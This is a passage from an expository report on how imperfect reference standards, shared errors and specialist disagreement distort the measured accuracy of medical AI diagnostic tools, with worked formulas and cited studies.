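If a second tool always gives the specialist's answer, it misses the same ten ill people and wrongly flags the same 45 well people. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95%, but the study reports 100% for both.

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
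| Perfect tool | 100% | 100% | 67% | 99% | 94.5% |
| Tool that copies the specialist | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool with the same error rates as the copying tool, but independent errors | 90% | 95% | 62% | 94% | 89.7% |

A hospital that used these results to choose between the first two tools would buy the worse one. The last two tools are equally accurate, and their scores differ only because one of them makes mistakes on the same patients as the specialist.

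A tool can match or beat a perfect tool's scores by copying only some of the specialist's answers. Suppose it copies the specialist's answers for a random subset of patients and judges the others independently, with the same error rates as the specialist. It matches the perfect tool's apparent sensitivity if it copies only 13% of the answers, and exceeds the perfect tool's overall agreement with the specialist if it copies just under half.

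Subtil and colleagues handle correlated errors by adding a term to each formula. For sensitivity it is

(*p* × *ξ* + (1 − *p*) × *ε*) / (share of patients the reference standard calls positive)

For specificity, the denominator is the share of people the standard calls negative. The covariance *ξ* (xi) measures how much more often the tool and the standard give the same answer about ill people than they would if their errors were unrelated, and the covariance *ε* (epsilon) does the same for well people. For the copying tool, the covariance term raises apparent sensitivity from 62% to 100%.

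The standard's mistakes lower the tool's measured accuracy, but mistakes that the two share raise it, sometimes above the tool's true accuracy. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that either effect can be larger. They considered a tool and a standard that each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with moderately correlated errors. In that case, the tool's sensitivity looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity. For example, if the tool copies half of the standard's answers, its apparent sensitivity is 69% at 10% prevalence and 89% at 90% prevalence.

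A tool's sensitivity is most easily overestimated when the reference standard misses many cases but gives no false alarms, because then the standard's mistakes don't lower the tool's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the standard detects only half of infected people and never flags anyone else. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the standard's, and 96% if its results among infected people correlate at 0.4 with the standard's.

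Subtil and colleagues point out that errors can also be negatively correlated, when two tests detect different groups of ill people. A tool that finds mainly the patients the reference standard misses would score even lower than predicted by the formulas that assume independent errors.

### Why training makes shared mistakes likely

Some images are hard for anyone to read, so a tool and a specialist would share some errors even if the tool had never seen a specialist's label. Training on specialists' labels adds to these shared errors, because the tool can also learn the specialists' regular mistakes, such as overlooking a certain kind of lesion. It cannot reproduce slips caused by tiredness, because nothing in the image predicts them.

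The most direct evidence comes from prostate cancer. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, trained four designs of neural network on MRI scans of 75 men who later had the prostate removed. They trained each design once on radiologists' outlines of the tumours and once on outlines made from the removed tissue. They had already used the tissue to remove false alarms from the radiologists' outlines, so most of the remaining errors were omissions. The radiologists had missed some cancers, and the volume they outlined was about 68% of what the tissue showed. In all four designs, networks trained on the radiologists' outlines were worse at finding cancer than networks trained on the tissue outlines.

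Tools can also pick up the habits of individual doctors. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 patient records by how ill the patient was. The researchers trained a separate program on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another database. The programs agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.26 between pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from training on so few records rather than from differences between the consultants. Still, a program that has learned one consultant's habits is likely to score higher when tested against that consultant's grades than against another's.

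Many developers test tools in conditions that hide such copying. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises studies that test a program only against the automated labels of the public dataset it was trained on.

The knee X-ray study described earlier, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tried to measure the effect of such errors. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 X-rays, with and without help from a program trained on a public collection's labels. Judged by that collection's labels, the help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Judged by the new panel of radiologists, on the 27 images that the panel did not find doubtful, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that errors shared by a tool and its reference labels inflate the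 tool's measured benefit, but the evidence is weak because the second comparison used fewer images and the panel's members often disagreed with one another before they met.

### An experiment with proven lung cancers

To measure the bias directly, researchers need cases that have both specialists' opinions and a more reliable reference standard. For *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 100 chest X-rays at Seoul National University Hospital. Fifty came from patients with lung cancer confirmed by tissue examination, and 50 from people with a normal CT scan. Eight of the cancers were not visible on the X-ray, and 23 were partly hidden by bones, the heart or other structures.

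Ten thoracic radiologists from seven institutions, with 9 to 18 years of experience, marked anything on the X-rays that might be cancer. They had no other information about the patients. Huh and colleagues used these answers to build five reference standards: the opinion of the most experienced radiologist, a majority vote of seven, a consensus of two, a consensus of three, and a latent class analysis of all ten.

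Ten other radiologists then read the same X-rays. A month later they read them again using Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers scored the readers and the program against each of the five standards and against the proven diagnoses. The table lists sensitivity, then specificity, and the readers' scores are from the session without the program.

| Reference standard | The standard's own accuracy | Readers | Program |
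|---|---|---|---|
| Proven diagnosis | – | 66.4%, 94.2% | 82.6%, 100% |
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2%, 94.2% | 77.3%, 88.2% | 87.0%, 86.6% |
| Majority vote of seven | 68.8%, 100% | 83.8%, 87.9% | 94.6%, 85.5% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2%, 100% | 84.6%, 84.7% | 97.5%, 83.5% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4%, 98.2% | 84.8%, 84.9% | 94.1%, 82.1% |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6%, 100% | 83.2%, 89.6% | 97.4%, 90.0% |

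All five expert standards overstated the readers' sensitivity by 11 to 18 percentage points and understated their specificity by 5 to 10. They also overstated the program's sensitivity and understated its specificity.

The readers and the panel must have missed many of the same cancers. The panel's majority vote never called a healthy person ill, so if the errors had been independent, the readers' measured sensitivity would have stayed at its true value of 66%, and the formula shows that their measured specificity would have dropped from 94% to 80%. The study instead measured a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%.

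The vote found about 34 of the 50 cancers and missed about 16. The readers found 84% of the cancers that the vote found and 66% of all 50, so they must have found only about 28% of those the vote missed. With this overlap in misses, the formula with the extra term predicts a specificity of 89%, close to the 88% that the study measured. Shared misses are therefore enough to explain both errors in the readers' scores.

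Huh and colleagues suggest that radiologists read X-rays in similar ways and mostly detect clearly visible nodules. They give a similar explanation for the program's results, which is that its developers trained it on X-rays with cancers that experts had been able to see.

#### The program's benefit

The expert standards also misrepresented how well the program performed. It made no false alarms on the healthy people, but its specificity measured against the majority vote was 85.5%, lower than the readers' 87.9%. The program found about nine of the 16 cancers that the vote missed, and each counted as a false alarm. It beat the readers in overall accuracy by 10.7 points when measured against the proven diagnoses, but by only 2.1 points against the vote.

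The readers' improvement with the program shrank in the same way. Their accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% against the proven diagnoses, but only from 86.5% to 87.0% against the panel's vote. When the program helped a reader notice a cancer that the panel had missed, the reader's correct answer counted as an error. A hospital with only the panel's labels might have decided the program was hardly worth buying.

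Huh and colleagues emphasise that latent class analysis came closest to the proven diagnoses. But it still overstated the readers' sensitivity by 17 points, because it cannot correct for misses that nearly all the radiologists share.

The study included only 50 cancers, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the vote's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 80%. Huh and colleagues give a much narrower interval of 67.0% to 70.6%, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the same patients. The exact sizes of the biases would also differ in a clinic, where far fewer than half the patients have cancer and some of the others have something that resembles it. Two of the researchers had received grants from Lunit, which benefits from the finding that expert panels undervalue its program. However, the calculations above use only the published percentages, so anyone can repeat them.

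### Other tools scored against two standards

A larger study found the same pattern using a different kind of evidence. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* tested an algorithm on people attending health checks. The main standard was CT, which shows much more than an X-ray, and it identified 618 people with abnormalities. Three radiologists judged that the abnormalities were visible on the X-ray in 405 of them. Under this narrower standard, the algorithm's area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.77 to 0.84. According to *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, the algorithm's sensitivity rose from 69.6% to 82.7%.

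The first set of figures measures how well the algorithm finds people with an abnormality, and the second measures how well it finds what a radiologist could see on an X-ray. Both are valid, but the first is the relevant one for a patient whose abnormality doesn't show on the X-ray.

The choice of standard can also change which tool looks best. Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested three commercial programs on X-rays of migrants bound for the United States.

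| Program | AUC against laboratory tests, mainly sputum cultures | AUC against radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| qXR | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CAD4TB | 0.71 | 0.87 |

CAD4TB ranked last by one standard and tied for first by the other. Shared errors may explain this, but so could other differences between the comparisons. The laboratory comparison covered 1,769 people and the radiologists' comparison 2,812. The radiologists also counted signs of old, healed tuberculosis as positive, whereas a culture detects living bacteria, so the two columns have partly different target conditions.

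In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard had a limited effect on the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests, unless one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. Such a mismatch puts the ranking of the two tests at risk, and it is easy to create with AI, for example by using radiologists as the standard when comparing a program trained on radiologists' labels with a blood test.

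Reviews that pool many studies also show higher accuracy when the standard is human judgment, though the studies differ in more than their standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Artificial Intelligence Methods in Medical Imaging* reports that programs for detecting tuberculosis had a pooled AUC of 0.95 in five studies that used human readers as the standard and 0.79 in nine that used Xpert, a laboratory test for the bacterium's DNA. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* reports a pooled sensitivity of 90.5% against expert opinion and 79.8% against tissue examination. The 79.8% figure has a confidence interval from 38% to 96%, so it is weak evidence by itself.

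Palmer, Seddon and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in a small study, *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*. They retrained CAD4TB on 445 children's X-rays that specialists had labelled by consensus, and tested it on 80 others. Its AUC was 0.72 against the specialists' consensus and 0.78 against confirmed tuberculosis. If it had mainly copied the specialists, the first figure should have been higher than the second. But only 22 children in the test set had confirmed tuberculosis, and the comparison left out children with an unconfirmed diagnosis, who are probably harder to classify. With them included, the AUC was 0.67.

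### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong, they can run the formulas backwards and calculate the tool's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. Gart and Buck published a method for this in 1966. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that it is equivalent to a later one by Staquet and colleagues, which works directly from the two-by-two table. The letters *a* to *d* stand for the same four counts as in the formulas for percent agreement, so *b* counts the patients whom only the tool calls positive and *c* those whom only the standard does. *N* is the total:

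corrected sensitivity = ((*a* + *b*) × *Sp*ᵣ − *b*) / (*a* + *c* − *N*(1 − *Sp*ᵣ))

corrected specificity = ((*c* + *d*) × *Se*ᵣ − *c*) / (*N* × *Se*ᵣ − (*a* + *c*))

For the perfect tool in the first example, *a* is 90, *b* is 10, *c* is 45 and *d* is 855. The corrected sensitivity is (100 × 0.95 − 10) / (135 − 50) = 85/85, or 100%. The corrected specificity is (900 × 0.9 − 45) / (900 − 135), which is also 100%.

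The correction needs accurate error rates for the standard, which usually come from an earlier study with other doctors and other patients. When the disease is rare, a small mistake in these rates can change the corrected result a lot. If the specialist's specificity was 95% but researchers believed it was 97%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 83% for the perfect tool. If they believed it was 93%, they would get 128%.

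Impossible results like this occur in practice. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied the method to a published study of two fluorescence devices for detecting tooth decay, with a dentist's visual inspection as the standard. The devices' corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For a milder stage of decay, the method implied that 120% of the teeth were affected, and it cut one device's specificity from 81% to 4%.

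Correcting for errors in the reference standard can substantially change a test's estimated accuracy. In a study of 261 people with HIV, researchers compared a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus with a biopsy that an earlier study had found to be 74% sensitive and 91% specific. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its specificity from 89% to 96%.

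All these calculations assume that the tool and the standard make errors independently. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the method was accurate when this was true, except at very high or very low prevalence, and performed poorly when the errors were correlated. For the tool that copies every answer, the method gives an impossible sensitivity of 151%, so researchers can at least see that something is wrong. The error is harder to notice for a tool that copies only one answer in ten, because its true sensitivity is 90% and the method gives a believable 96%.

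*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a correction that uses the experts' kappa in place of known error rates. This is convenient because researchers can measure kappa by having several experts read the same cases. However, kappa reflects only the mistakes on which experts disagree, so it doesn't capture the error when every radiologist overlooks the same nodule.

#### Two tests in two populations

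Hui and Walter found a way to estimate a test's accuracy without knowing the reference standard's error rates. Researchers give both the test and the standard to people from two populations with different prevalences. The results provide three independent numbers in each population, or six in total, to estimate six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of both the test and the standard, and the prevalence in each population.

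Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second. It estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine test 3.1%. These rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by culture. Because all the patients in that study had the disease, it could not be used to check the estimated false alarm rates.

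Hui and Walter's method assumes that a test makes errors at the same rate in both populations, but sensitivity usually falls when patients have milder disease, and schoolchildren and sanatorium patients are unlikely to be equally ill. It also assumes independent errors, which Hui and Walter considered reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests don't fit that description well, and neither do an AI program and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray.

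#### Limits when the overlap is unknown

Researchers who don't know how often the tool and the labels are wrong on the same cases can still calculate the best and worst cases for measured accuracy. Chavoshi and colleagues did this for a tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity, labels with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a prevalence of 30%. If the errors overlap as little as possible, the tool's apparent sensitivity is 61.8% and its apparent specificity is 74.2%. If they overlap as much as possible, the same formulas give 91.2% and 89.4%. The paper reports 81.6% and 95.2% for this best case, apparently because it divided by the number of cases the tool called positive or negative instead of the number labeled positive or negative.

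A single tool could therefore appear to have almost any sensitivity between 62% and 91%, even though neither the tool nor the accuracy of the labels had changed. Testing more patients against the same labels would not narrow that range. To narrow it, researchers would need to find the true diagnosis of at least some patients another way, and count how often the tool and the specialists were wrong about the same patient.

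## Borderline cases on which specialists divide

When a radiologist misses a visible tumour, the reference standard is wrong. But specialists with the same information sometimes disagree without an obvious mistake on either side. Giving every case a single label hides these borderline cases, because the label doesn't record how close the vote was.

CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, shows how common they can be. Five radiologists independently judged 500 of its X-rays for findings such as an enlarged heart, and the majority's answer became the label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, sorted the X-rays by how the panel had voted. Their figures imply that 151 X-rays have the label "enlarged heart":

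| Radiologists who saw an enlarged heart | X-rays |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 73 |
| 3 of 5 | 72 |

A tool loses the same amount for answering "no" on any of the 151 cases, including the 72 on which two of the five radiologists also answered "no".

### Three causes of disagreement

Some disagreements come from slips, as when a tired radiologist overlooks an obvious nodule or clicks the wrong box. These cases have a right answer, and the other specialists usually give it, so a majority vote works well. If five specialists each make a slip on 5% of clear cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only about 0.1% of them.

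Specialists also disagree when the case file lacks the information needed to settle the diagnosis. A photograph of a mole can't show whether it has grown since last year. A doctor in a clinic would ask the patient or take a sample, but a doctor labelling photographs has to guess. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, call this inherent uncertainty and point out that hiring more specialists or training them better doesn't remove it. It can affect a large part of a dataset. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used photographs that people had taken of their own skin. Three dermatologists reviewed each of 716 cases, and all three considered the images good enough to grade in only 318. When a case is missing information, the majority label records the most common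 guess, which may be wrong.

In other cases, specialists see the same thing but draw the line in different places. Some premature babies develop abnormal blood vessels in the retina. When the changes are marked enough, doctors call them Plus disease, an important criterion for treatment. According to *SmartPlus*, which describes a program that scores these changes on a continuous scale, experts classify Plus disease differently mainly because they use different cut-points. If five experts all score a baby's vessels at 6 out of 10, but three diagnose Plus disease from 5 upwards and two from 7, the vote is 3 to 2, although nobody has made a mistake. Replacing one of the three with an expert who diagnoses from 7 would reverse the label. Specialists can agree on a cut-point through adjudication, as the retina specialists did when they settled on one disc diameter, but another panel might choose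 a different one.

A close vote is an unstable basis for a label. If 60% of all specialists would call a case positive, a panel of five deciding by majority vote will label it negative about one time in three. If 80% would, that happens about one time in 17. Asking a third specialist to settle a tie doesn't solve the problem because, as Elangovan and colleagues note, a different arbiter might have decided the other way.

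#### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to measure how much various causes contribute to disagreement among physicians. In the HealthBench benchmark, physicians checked whether chatbots' answers to health questions met set criteria, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. The 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

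How strict or lenient each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case, or on how a particular physician reacted to it.

Physicians had separately tagged some of the questions according to whether the medicine was uncertain or the question lacked information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement:

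| Type of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was unsettled, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should acknowledge the uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when information was missing, which is encouraging because a benchmark's designers can add information to a question. But the overall effect is small, since the tags account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

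The study's data cannot separate slips from real differences of opinion, because 94% of the cases had only two judges and no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) agreed with their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time. The physicians in the study graded written answers, so the results may not carry over to diagnosing patients.

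Stutz and colleagues studied disagreement over diagnosis itself by showing two American dermatologists skin cases on which a panel had divided. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes by the panel. The exercise was informal, but its result is consistent with the HealthBench result.

### The coin-toss model

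Elangovan and colleagues use a simple model to work out how well a specialist can score when the panel that set the labels was divided. Let *p* be the share of specialists who hold the majority view on a case. They assume that another specialist with the same training will choose the majority answer with probability *p*, like a coin weighted to land on heads that often. Over many such cases:

expected accuracy = *p*

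"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority label, which this report calls the concordance rate. Answering by tossing a fair coin will match the majority half the time, whatever *p* is. The next table gives the results for a test of 100 cases.

| Share holding the majority view (*p*) | Specialist's expected score | Coin-tosser's expected score | Specialist's chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
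| 50% | 50 | 50 | Almost zero |
| 60% | 60 | 50 | About 1 in 60,000 |
| 90% | 90 | 50 | 99% |

A specialist who scores 60% on these cases is expected to beat a coin-tosser by only ten points. The coin-tosser will equal or beat the specialist in about 9% of tests of 100 cases and about a third of tests of 20 cases. A tool that scores 60% on cases like these may be as good as a specialist or not much better than guessing.

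The formula assumes that members of a divided panel answer at random. That assumption fits disagreement caused by missing information better than disagreement caused by different cut-points. Specialists with different cut-points each apply their own consistently, so one who draws the line where most colleagues do will match nearly all the majority labels, while one who draws it elsewhere may match few of them. Their average can still be 60%, but their individual scores will vary far more than if they answered at random.

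A tool can score higher than *p*. Suppose that, for each case in a group, 60% of all specialists would call it positive. A panel of five would then label about 68% of the cases positive. A tool that always gave the more popular answer would match the panel on 68% of the cases, whereas an individual specialist would match it on 54%. Richie and colleagues found that programs scored higher than people on data with a lot of disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues reply that luck alone could explain gaps of that size, since a specialist with an expected score of 60 out of 100 will score between 50 and 70 in 97% of tests.

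#### F1 for rare findings

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Let *m* be the share of cases that the majority calls positive. A specialist who matches the majority with probability *p* has true positives on a share *m* × *p* of all cases, and makes errors of one kind or the other on a share 1 − *p*. So

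expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

| | *m* = 50% | *m* = 10% | *m* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, *p* = 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Specialist, *p* = 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A specialist who agrees with colleagues nine times out of ten gets an F1 of 0.15 when one case in a hundred is positive. Most of that specialist's positive answers are false alarms by the majority's standard, for the same reason that positive predictive value falls when a disease is rare. An F1 of 0.6 may therefore be excellent for one finding and mediocre for another, and readers need both *p* and *m* to interpret it.

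### Chest X-rays sorted by the panel's certainty

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on the CheXpert X-rays. Three radiologists who had not helped set the labels judged the same 500 images for nine findings, as did four general-purpose AI models from 2025 and 2026: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.0 and 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers asked each AI model whether the patient had each finding.

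On average, the three radiologists matched the label 95% of the time on images where the panel was unanimous and 63% of the time on images where it had split 3 to 2. The second figure is close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts. The same three people judged the same kind of image in both cases, so their skill hadn't changed.

Radiologists and AI models differed most on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then F1.

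| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3.0 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98%, 0.98 | 72%, 0.76 | 72%, 0.76 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90%, 0.93 | 77%, 0.86 | 76%, 0.85 |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67%, 0.72 | 62%, 0.75 | 60%, 0.74 |

On the unanimous X-rays, the radiologists were 26 points more accurate than either model. On the split ones, they were only five to seven points more accurate, and both models overtook them on F1.

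The models' higher F1 reflects how often they answered "yes", not skill. The panel's majority saw a device in 29 of the 50 split X-rays, so a program that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists'. The published scores imply that Gemini 3.0 answered "yes" on at least 46 of the 50, and GPT-5.1 on at least 47. F1 ignores correct negatives, so a tool that rarely answers "no" can score well when positives are common. The radiologists were still more accurate than the models, though on only 50 X-rays the difference could be due to chance.

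An overall score can hide differences like these. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3.0 had nearly the same F1 across all 500 X-rays, 0.68 and 0.66. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, the radiologists' F1 was 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.35, but only six of those X-rays were positive. Accuracy covers all 162, so the radiologists' 98% against Gemini's 91% is better evidence that the model was weaker on clear cases.

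Testing on divided cases can also rank two tools in the wrong order. Gemini 3.0 did better than the older Gemini 2.5 on X-rays where the specialists were unanimous, but Gemini 2.5 did slightly better on those where they split 3 to 2.

For yes-or-no findings, Elangovan and colleagues advise against judging a tool by its overall score when that score is below 80%. They recommend collecting several opinions on each case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, as the lung cancer experiment showed.

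### Averaging over the possible right answers

Stutz and colleagues wanted to keep cases on which specialists disagreed in the test without pretending to know the answer. Their programs chose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had each given a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The standard method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, and treats the condition with the most points as the right answer.

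The alternative, which the researchers revised in 2025, has four steps:

1. Turn the points into a probability for each condition.
2. Draw 1,000 random variations on this set of probabilities, to represent the range of opinions that would be consistent with the dermatologists' lists.
3. For each variation, treat the most probable condition as the right answer and score the program against it.
4. Average the scores.

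A setting called reliability controls how much the variations differ. At complete trust in the dermatologists, the variations are identical and the method gives the same result as the standard one. Stutz and colleagues also tried a second statistical model, which estimates the probabilities directly from the rankings.

In one example, the panel thought a growth was most likely a haemangioma, a harmless cluster of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Haemangioma came first in some variations and melanoma in others. Program A listed haemangioma among its three suggestions but not melanoma, while program B listed both. If haemangioma were the single right answer, both programs would get full marks. With averaging, program A scored 0.70 under one statistical model and 0.52 under the other, while program B scored 1.00 and 0.99.

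The most probable condition was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases in the test set. A program's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the best and worst variations, which is enough to change which program a developer would choose. The standard method generally gave higher scores than averaging. Scores fell much further when a program's top two or three suggestions had to match the panel's, and the ranking of the four programs changed.

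Stutz and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation overestimates performance, but their figures support a narrower claim. Their average shows how well a program would agree with other plausible labels for the same photographs. Only a test that settled the diagnosis could show how often the program was correct. Random variation in the labels lowers the score of any program that agrees with the panel's favourite diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is right. The size of the reduction also depends on the reliability setting, which researchers can't easily measure, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of settings.

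### Soft scoring

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the share of votes as the label, known as a soft label, which requires no random sampling. A case with three positive votes out of five counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

The ordinary AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs that a tool ranks in the right order. The soft version is

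soft AUC = sum of *p*ⱼ × (1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*₊ × *n*₋)

The sum covers every pair in which the tool scores case *j* above case *i*, and *p* is each case's share of positive votes. The *p* values add up to *n*₊, and the 1 − *p* values add up to *n*₋.

Suppose five specialists vote on four cases. Case 1 gets five positive votes, case 2 gets three, case 3 gets two and case 4 gets none. By majority, cases 1 and 2 are positive and cases 3 and 4 are negative. Both *n*₊ and *n*₋ are 2. Three tools rank the cases from most to least suspicious:

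| | Ranking | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Tool Y | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Tool Z | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

For tool X, the six pairs contribute 0.4, 0.6, 1, 0.36, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 3.36, and dividing by 4 gives 0.84. No tool can score higher on these cases, because cases 2 and 3 each count partly as positive and partly as negative.

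Tool Y ranks a case with a split vote above a unanimous one. Ordinary AUC doesn't penalise this because both cases are labelled "positive". Tool Z's only error is swapping the two split-vote cases, which differ by a single vote, but this lowers its ordinary AUC by a quarter. Soft AUC ranks Z above Y.

Lionetti and colleagues found such reversals in the rankings of real programs. They compared four older image-recognition networks on skin photographs and chest X-rays. For collapsed lungs in a Vietnamese X-ray collection, the network with the best ordinary AUC (0.958) fell to third by soft AUC (0.903), behind one that scored 0.924. They also rescored ten programs from a public CheXpert ranking. For enlarged hearts, the leader dropped to sixth and the fourth-place program moved to first. But those two programs had soft AUCs of 0.832 and 0.836, so the change in order means little for patients.

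Lionetti and colleagues tested whether soft scoring gives more stable rankings by repeatedly drawing random samples from each case's votes and ranking the networks again. The order was significantly more stable with soft AUC than with ordinary AUC in three of nine tasks. For average precision, another common measure of how well a tool ranks cases, the soft version gave a more stable order in eight of nine.

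Soft scoring rewards a tool for giving intermediate probabilities on cases where specialists are divided. This is useful when they disagree because they use different cut-points, since the vote shows roughly where a case lies on the scale. It is less useful when they disagree because information is missing. If two of five radiologists suspect a nodule and it later proves to be cancer, soft scoring against their votes would favor a tool that gave a 40% probability of cancer over one that correctly gave a high probability. Elangovan and colleagues add that no scoring method can make up for a dataset in which experts split almost evenly on most cases, since even an expert would score close to chance.

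### Leaving out the divided cases

Many researchers avoid the problem by removing divided cases from the test. The argument is that nobody knows the right answer, so it would be unfair to mark a tool wrong for agreeing with two specialists out of five.

In LIDC-IDRI, a widely used public collection of CT scans, up to four radiologists rated each lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer, from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to be malignant. Researchers usually drop nodules whose combined rating is 3. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) dropped 949 of 2,505 nodules, or 38%. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) combined the ratings differently and dropped 612 of 2,557, or 24%, "as previous studies did". *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* (2026) still left such nodules out of its scores. *Evaluating Multi-Task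 Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) also left them out, but warned that excluding them should not count as an improvement in clinical reliability, because doctors have to deal with indeterminate nodules.

When specialists disagree about a case, the answer can usually still be found. A nodule is either cancer or it isn't, and a tissue sample or a few years of follow-up would usually show which. Disagreement among radiologists shows only that they could not tell from the scan. It is more plausible that nobody can know the answer when specialists disagree over a cut-point, since there may be no fact about which side of the line a patient is on. Even then, researchers could check whether the tool places the patient near the line.

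Doctors most want help with the cases that divide specialists. A radiologist gains little from a program that confirms an obvious cancer. A hospital also can't exclude the disputed cases when it uses the program, because it doesn't know in advance which scans specialists would disagree about.

Dropping them raises the score, often by a lot. The CheXpert results for enlarged hearts allow a direct calculation with the same program and the same radiologists:

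| X-rays in the test | Number | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3.0's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 81% | 75% |
| Without the 3-to-2 votes | 358 | 88% | 81% |
| Unanimous only | 162 | 98% | 91% |

A developer could raise the program's accuracy by 16 points just by choosing which X-rays to count.

Skin images show the same pattern. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports how often the right condition was among a program's first three suggestions. On cases from clinics, the program succeeded 82% of the time where a panel of three dermatologists was unanimous, 75% where two agreed and 63% where all three differed. Dermatologists who took the same test scored 92%, 75% and 62%. They did better than the program only where the panel was unanimous, so a test limited to those cases would also have exaggerated their overall lead.

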